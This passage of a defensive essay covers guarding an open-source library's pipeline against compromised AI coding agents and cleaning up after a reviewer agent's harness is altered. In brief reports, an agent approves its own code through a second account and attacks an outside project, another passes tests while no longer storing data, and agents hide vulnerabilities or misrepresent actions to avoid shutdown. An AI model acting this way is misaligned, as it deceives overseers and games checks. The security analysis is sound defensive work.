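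Reading the formal statement is usually much less work than reading the program, but not always. Xena describes a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture that depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions. The certificate rule would also need definitions of what a certificate file contains and how to read one, and a reader could miss a flaw in them.

Sometimes the code supplied with a result does not prove that result. Of 290 OpenAI mathematics papers that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 in which the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. Symbolic Software (2026), which was in a public dispute with the developers concerned, reports a worse mismatch in a verified library for ML-KEM, an encryption standard. The formal specification was wrong from August 2024 onwards. Nobody noticed because the project's settings made the proof assistant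 accept that module without proof, while its status page listed the module as verified. A recipient can catch this by having the proof assistant list every assumption the proof relies on, as the xv6 project does automatically.

Translating English into a formal rule is hard to automate. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than any problem a computer can solve. They show that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not follow the written argument, though this doesn't make the Lean proof invalid. For software, the company cares only about the theorem, so any valid proof will do, but someone still has to state the theorem first as an English sentence about impostors.

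Checks can miss properties that nobody thought to write down. In *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) recalls a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data, yet still passed the tests. Similarly, a library could obey the certificate rule and still send the user's passwords to a stranger. Another rule could restrict the library to a list of permitted connections and files, but the company would have to think of it first.

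The company can test the specification itself by deleting the name comparison from a copy of the library and asking an agent to prove the rule anyway. If the proof succeeds, the rule is too weak. Trying a few concrete cases also helps, and would have exposed the false Goldbach statement, which fails at 20.

### Verified compilers and the machine underneath

A proof about source code applies to the executable only if the compiler translates the code correctly. CompCert, a C compiler verified in Rocq, comes with a proof that it preserves the behaviour of any program whose behaviour the language defines. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes it as one of the first major successes in verifying large software. Random testing with Csmith in 2011 found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimisations but found some in its unverified parts.

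CakeML is a compiler for a relative of the language ML. Its developers ran it on its own source inside a proof assistant, which produced machine code with a proof of its correctness. They didn't rely on an older compiler's executable to translate the source, so a backdoor like Thompson's could not enter at that step.

Another approach is to prove properties of the finished executable. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the company believes is the first published proof covering an entire Linux program in the machine code of ordinary PCs. A buggy or subverted compiler could not invalidate such a proof, but the proof does depend on an accurate model of the processor and of Linux.

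Ten agents built lean-zip, a compression program, in Lean and proved that decompressing any compressed data under one gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how Claude then attacked the program with more than 105 million fuzzing runs. The runs found no memory errors in the verified code, but a malformed archive could crash the program in the part that reads archives, about which nobody had proved anything.

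They also found a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. The proofs had assumed that this code was correct. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved *n* + 24, but the computer's arithmetic wraps around to zero at 2⁶⁴. A 156-byte file with a declared size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore made the runtime reserve only 23 bytes and then try to read the full amount into them.

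A checker also depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor. Diverse double-compiling can test the compiler that built the checker, but the operating system could supply the checker with a different file from the one the user will install, and a faulty processor could turn a rejection into an acceptance. The company can run con-ron and nanoda on different operating systems and different makes of processor, and accept the library only if both accept the proof.

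## How should a pipeline with agents be arranged, and how is it cleaned after a compromise?

A proof of the certificate rule would cover only one property of the download library, so the maintainer needs other defences for the rest. The table shows what each defence does before a release reaches users. A defence "stops" a compromise if it protects users even when every other defence fails. It "narrows" a compromise if it catches only some cases or makes the attack harder.

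| Compromise | Rebuilding | Provenance | Second compiler | Several versions | Second reviewer | Checker | Limited permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned weights that all the agents share | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | narrows | narrows |
| Altered harness on one agent | narrows | narrows | nothing | narrows | narrows | narrows | narrows |
| Planted text, or an agent's own conduct | nothing | nothing | nothing | narrows | narrows | narrows | narrows |
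| W leaves out the name comparison | nothing | nothing | nothing | narrows | narrows | stops | nothing |
| R approves a bad change | nothing | nothing | nothing | narrows | narrows | narrows | nothing |
| W adds a malicious dependency | nothing | narrows | nothing | nothing | narrows | narrows | narrows |
| B, or a thief with its key, alters the package | stops | narrows | nothing | nothing | nothing | narrows | narrows |
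| Subverted compiler | nothing | nothing | stops | narrows | nothing | narrows | nothing |
| An agent plants a false sentence in the rules file | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | nothing | narrows | stops |
| Agents copy a bad practice | nothing | nothing | nothing | narrows | narrows | narrows | narrows |

Each of these defenses depends on a condition. The checker stops the missing comparison only if someone other than the writing agent W wrote the rule. Rebuilding stops tampering by the build service B only if users or the registry refuse packages that rebuilders cannot reproduce. Limited permissions protect the rules file only if a person reads every change to it.

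Several versions written in different languages offer some protection against a subverted compiler, because each language needs its own compiler. They don't protect against a malicious dependency, which can copy a user's files while the version that contains it returns the right answer. A second reviewer who reads the same false sentence in the rules file will believe it too. Limited permissions don't help with the missing comparison because writing that code is W's job.

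Nothing in the table protects against poisoned weights shared by all the agents, which is a good reason to run W and the reviewing agent R on different models.

### Separate credentials

Suppose W, R and B all start out using the maintainer's own account, as is common. According to OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, many developers let coding agents act without asking for approval and with all of the developer's permissions. The maintainer first gives each agent its own identity and only the access its job requires.

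| Agent | May | May not |
|---|---|---|
| W | read the repository, write to its own branches, open pull requests | approve, merge or publish |
| R | read proposed changes, post a verdict | write code, merge, or read W's or B's credentials |
| B | read merged source, start a build, request a signature | change the source or read the signing key |

No agent does the merging. The repository merges a change automatically once it has the required approvals.

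Australia's cyber security agency, ASD's ACSC, recommends much the same in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. It advises giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, issuing credentials for powerful actions only when an agent needs them, and keeping agents from writing to their own logs. The guidance illustrates the risk with a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent.

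Setup might take the maintainer a few days, and agents will sometimes stop because they lack a permission they turn out to need. When a build breaks, B can no longer repair the settings itself and has to open a pull request, so a release may wait overnight.

### Approval and instructions

The second step is to bar agents from approving their own work. The repository should apply this rule to the model and harness behind an account as well as to the account name, because the agent in the AISI incident used a second account to praise its own code. Outside contributors can hide which model and harness they run, so an approval from an unknown account should not count.

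A person must also approve any change to an agent's instructions, permissions or build settings. ASD's ACSC and its partners would bar agents from changing their own privileges and have the system's designers, not the agent, decide which actions need human approval. Changes to rules files should need the same approval. Balter and Wheeler (2025), in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions*, advise developers to give coding assistants instructions that focus on security, but an attacker who can edit the file containing those instructions can use it to weaken security.

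### Dependencies that wait a week

The third step is to pin dependencies by recording the exact version and hash of each package, so that a build cannot silently use a different one. The maintainer also waits until a new version has been public for seven days before adopting it, which gives other people time to discover an attack.

A one-week delay would have been long enough to avoid the altered Claude Code extension, which Cursor removed after about 11 hours. It might also help against an attack like Shai-Hulud, which compromised nearly 500 npm packages in September 2025, according to The Stack. But the first backdoored version of xz was public for about five weeks before Andres Freund found the backdoor, and Induc spread for about a year. The delay takes little effort and helps against attacks that are noticed quickly, but it is a poor defence against attackers who stay hidden for longer.

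Its main drawback is that the library also waits a week for repairs. This drawback is growing because frontier models can now find vulnerabilities themselves, as NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) warns. The maintainer could exempt repairs for flaws that attackers are already using, which are a small minority. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports more than 40,000 newly catalogued vulnerabilities in 2025 and about 400 newly listed as exploited, or roughly one for every hundred. An attacker could abuse the exemption by describing a malicious version as an urgent repair, so a person should decide each case.

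### Reviewers and releases

Fourth, after W submits a change, the repository picks the reviewer at random from a pool of models that excludes W's own. An attacker then cannot test an attack in advance against one known reviewer, but models share enough blind spots to limit the gain. The maintainer has to pay several suppliers, test every model in the pool on known flaws, and repeat the tests whenever a supplier updates a model.

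Last, the signing service signs a release only after two outside organizations have rebuilt it and obtained the same hash. For 50 releases a year, this takes some computing time and perhaps a few hours' wait per release, plus the initial work of making the build reproducible. Users must also check the signature. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide from two open-source foundations, points out that signed packages reassure users "only when verified".

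### Where a human decision is worth most

If the library's 2,000 yearly changes average 100 lines each, one person reading at the recommended 200 lines an hour would need 1,000 hours to read them all, and few projects have that much time for review.

Human attention is most useful where one decision affects many later ones or is hard to undo. Here, that means the certificate rule, the agents' instructions, the build settings, new dependencies and exemptions from the delay. Suppose that each year there are 50 changes to the certificate check, instructions or build settings, and 40 new dependencies. Reviewers read each change, and for each dependency they ask whether the library needs it and who maintains it. At half an hour each, this takes 45 hours, less than a twentieth of the time needed to read everything.

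ASD's ACSC and its partners similarly suggest ranking agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They accept approval by several agents when the stakes are moderate, and also want a person's approval when the stakes are high.

### R turns out to have been compromised for ten days

On June 20, the maintainer discovers that someone altered R's harness on June 10. In those ten days, R approved 55 changes, eight of them by W, and B built and published two releases.

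The maintainer first suspends R, pauses merges and releases, and copies the logs before anyone starts cleaning. Deciding what to switch off is difficult under pressure, so Saul (2026), who manages a security incident response team for Amazon Web Services customers, advises preparing a decision tree in advance. It should show what the team can isolate without breaking production and the consequences of doing nothing. Eddy (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA also wants organizations to contain agentic AI intrusions faster.

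The maintainer next revokes R's own credentials and any others that appear in its session logs. R could only post verdicts, so B's signing key is safe unless the logs show otherwise. Under the original arrangement, R would have had the maintainer's full access, and the attacker could have published releases directly.

Then the maintainer traces what descends from R:

```
suspect = everything R produced since June 10
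repeat:
    add every artifact that used a suspect artifact as an input
until the list stops growing
```

The first round adds the 55 changes and the second adds the two releases. This works only if a signed record links each change to the review verdict that approved it, but ordinary build provenance doesn't include reviews. Some descendants, such as a note that W copied from R's comments into its memory, may not appear in any record.

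Taken literally, the procedure also marks nearly everything written after June 10, because every later session read source code that contained the suspect changes. The maintainer can put that later work on a secondary list and start with the 55 changes, since clearing them removes most of the reason to doubt the rest. Without such a list, the maintainer might have to shut everything down to be safe. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that failing to establish the scope of an incident can lead to an excessive shutdown of the whole system.

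The start date also needs evidence. If the maintainer had recorded the harness's hash only once a week, the alteration could have happened up to seven days earlier. The window would then be 17 days, and the list would contain about 93 changes.

| Order | What to recheck | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two releases, and changes to the certificate check or build settings | People are already using the releases, and one flaw here affects every user |
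| 2 | New dependencies, and notes R left where other agents read them | They can keep causing harm after R is gone |
| 3 | Repairs that R rejected | The flaws they fixed may still be in the library |
| 4 | The other approved changes | An attacker may have chosen an unlikely file |
| 5 | Later work that relied on any of these | It may repeat or depend on a flaw |

This ranking sets the order of review, but the low-ranked code still needs to be reviewed. An attacker who expects the certificate check to be reviewed first may have hidden the backdoor in code that seems unimportant.

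Users need a replacement before all of this is finished, so the maintainer withdraws the two releases, warns users, and rebuilds the library from the June 9 source, using tools from before that date. The rebuilt library needs a higher version number than the withdrawn releases, or most installers will not offer it as an update. The rollback also removes any real security fixes among the 55 changes, so the maintainer should restore those as soon as somebody has reviewed them again. The maintainer also restores R's harness, memory and rules files to their June 9 versions, on a fresh machine.

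The new reviewer must be independent of R. It should run on a different model and harness, should not have been trained on R's output, and should not see R's verdicts or comments. The checkers must also be independent of R. For example, if one of the 55 changes edited the test that presents a certificate with the wrong name, the maintainer should run the June 9 copy of that test.

At 100 lines each, the 55 changes come to 5,500 lines, or about 28 hours of reading. People can read that much, and so can a second agent. If the maintainer had no record of which changes R approved or when, all 2,000 of the year's changes would be suspect and reading them would take 1,000 hours.

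SANS, a security training organization, asks companies whether they could prove that nobody tampered with their artifacts, or only say that they found no evidence of tampering. Re-reviewing the 55 changes can only support a claim that no evidence was found. Matching rebuilds can support a claim of proof for the packages, but not for the source.

### Why R should not clean up after itself

If the altered harness changed R's verdicts, it can change R's report on a recheck of them in the same way. R has worked with the code before, is already set up and could do the recheck in minutes, but the report would still come from the suspect agent.

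Restoring the harness first doesn't fully solve the problem, because R may still read a false note in its memory and repeat an honest mistake, and a fault in the weights would remain. R also can't be expected to remove the flaw by improving itself, since Roesner and Kohno's contaminated agents mostly kept their flaw unless a benchmark targeted it. ASD's ACSC and its partners also warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal vulnerabilities instead of reporting them.

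R's answers can still provide leads, because if R points to a bad change, somebody else can look at the code and confirm it. But the maintainer learns almost nothing if R reports that everything is fine.

### What official guidance covers

The international guidance led by ASD's ACSC comes closest to the arrangement described here. It recommends testing the procedures for recovering from a compromised agent and keeping a way to return an agent to "known-good" behaviour. It also notes that one compromised agent can mislead others that trust it.

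The guidance recommends that agents approve or cross-check one another's work, but not that they run on different models or otherwise fail independently. It also covers restoring a compromised agent, but not rechecking the work that agent has already approved. In the example, the maintainer could follow the guidance carefully, restore R, and leave all 55 changes in the library.

The guidance also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Few people would call releasing a library that thousands of programs use for updates low-risk. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has similarly warned that AI-generated code presents "intolerable risks" for many organizations, according to ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*. Many projects already go beyond this advice and need guidance for their current situation.

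In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term, and their definition of an agent is broad enough to include ordinary coding agents. The ten practices are voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or evaluate powerful agents, though they may also apply to organizations that deploy them. Several suit the library's pipeline, including single-use machines, a list of permitted network addresses, and communication between agents only through intended channels. The agencies also advise designing security to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations.

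The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. A footnote excludes actions caused mainly by planted instructions or a deliberately backdoored model, because an adversary has in effect instructed the agent. AISI's agent fits the definition because it attacked an outside project on its own initiative. R's harness was altered, so R falls outside the definition and would come under ordinary cybersecurity guidance. The distinction matters for research into why agents misbehave, but the maintainer may not know on the morning of June 20 which kind of incident this is, so the first steps should be the same for both.

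The practices also include contacting affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that these practices still leave victims exposed.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC published interim advice in August 2026 on isolating agents, supervising them and limiting their access, and formal guidance will replace it. NIST (2026) is taking comments until December 18 on a draft catalogue of attacks on agents and ways to mitigate them. It is also publishing a series on agents' identities, which includes *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

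Guidance for open-source projects focuses on other problems. Aniszczyk and colleagues help maintainers handle large numbers of AI-written contributions and vulnerability reports, and recommend publishing a security policy and a description of the threats that matter to a project. They mention that someone could tamper with a model but do not address it.

### Reporting duties under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act

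The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers of products that contain software to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect a product's security. This duty, set out in Article 14, applies from September 11, 2026. An incident is severe if, among other things, it has put malicious code into a product or could do so. The compromise of a reviewer might therefore count as a severe incident before anyone has found a bad change.

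| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | within 24 hours of learning of it | within 24 hours of learning of it |
| Fuller notification | within 72 hours of learning of it | within 72 hours of learning of it |
| Final report | within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available | within a month of the fuller notification |

Manufacturers send these reports to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform affected users. A volunteer who publishes a free library outside any commercial activity is not a manufacturer, but a company that sells a product containing the library is. Foundations that support open-source projects have lighter duties and face no fines.

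The deadlines make good records more valuable. With a signed list of R's approvals, a manufacturer could name the affected releases in its early warning, and two people could read the 55 changes before the 72-hour notification was due. Otherwise, the manufacturer would have to report an incident without knowing its scope.

The Act does not require anyone to record which agent wrote or approved a change. Its wider security requirements, which apply from December 2027, include a list of a product's software components. That list would show that a product contains the library but not that R approved part of it. Aniszczyk and colleagues foresee that companies facing the Act's steep fines and tight deadlines may make their own copies of slow-moving projects. If so, a repair to the original library might never reach some of its users.

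### Is this too much checking?

One drawback of heavy checking is false alarms. In Dong's study, an AI reviewer that read each program eight times blocked 16% of the correct ones. At that rate, the library's 2,000 changes would produce more than 300 false objections a year. Some may take as long to assess as vulnerability reports, which take a developer one to eight hours each, according to Aniszczyk and colleagues. Fifty such objections would take 50 to 400 hours. A maintainer with that workload may start dismissing objections unread.

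Delaying a release to wait for rebuilders can also be dangerous, because users keep running the old version in the meantime, with any flaws the new one fixes.

Only a few companies supply the strongest models, so a project that requires approval from two companies' models depends on both suppliers. An outage at either would halt merging, and both would see all the code. A supplier's safety filters could also block analysis of malicious code just when the maintainer needs it. SANS asks companies whether they could switch to a model they control if their supplier refused during an incident. Large firms can arrange this more easily than volunteers can, and Aniszczyk and colleagues already see a divide between developers who can afford AI tools and those who cannot.

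These objections are strong against adding more AI reviewers to every change, but weaker against the rest of the arrangement. Separate credentials add almost no work per change. The wrong-name test runs in seconds, raises few false alarms and needs no model. Companies and Linux distributions that depend on the library could share the work of rebuilding it. The maintainer could use one AI reviewer for routine changes and a second only for the certificate check, the build settings and new dependencies. If a supplier fails, an open-weight model on the maintainer's own machine could take over, even if it is weaker.

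A volunteer with time for only one step should separate the credentials. This prevents whoever takes control of R from also publishing the next release, although it won't make R a better reviewer.
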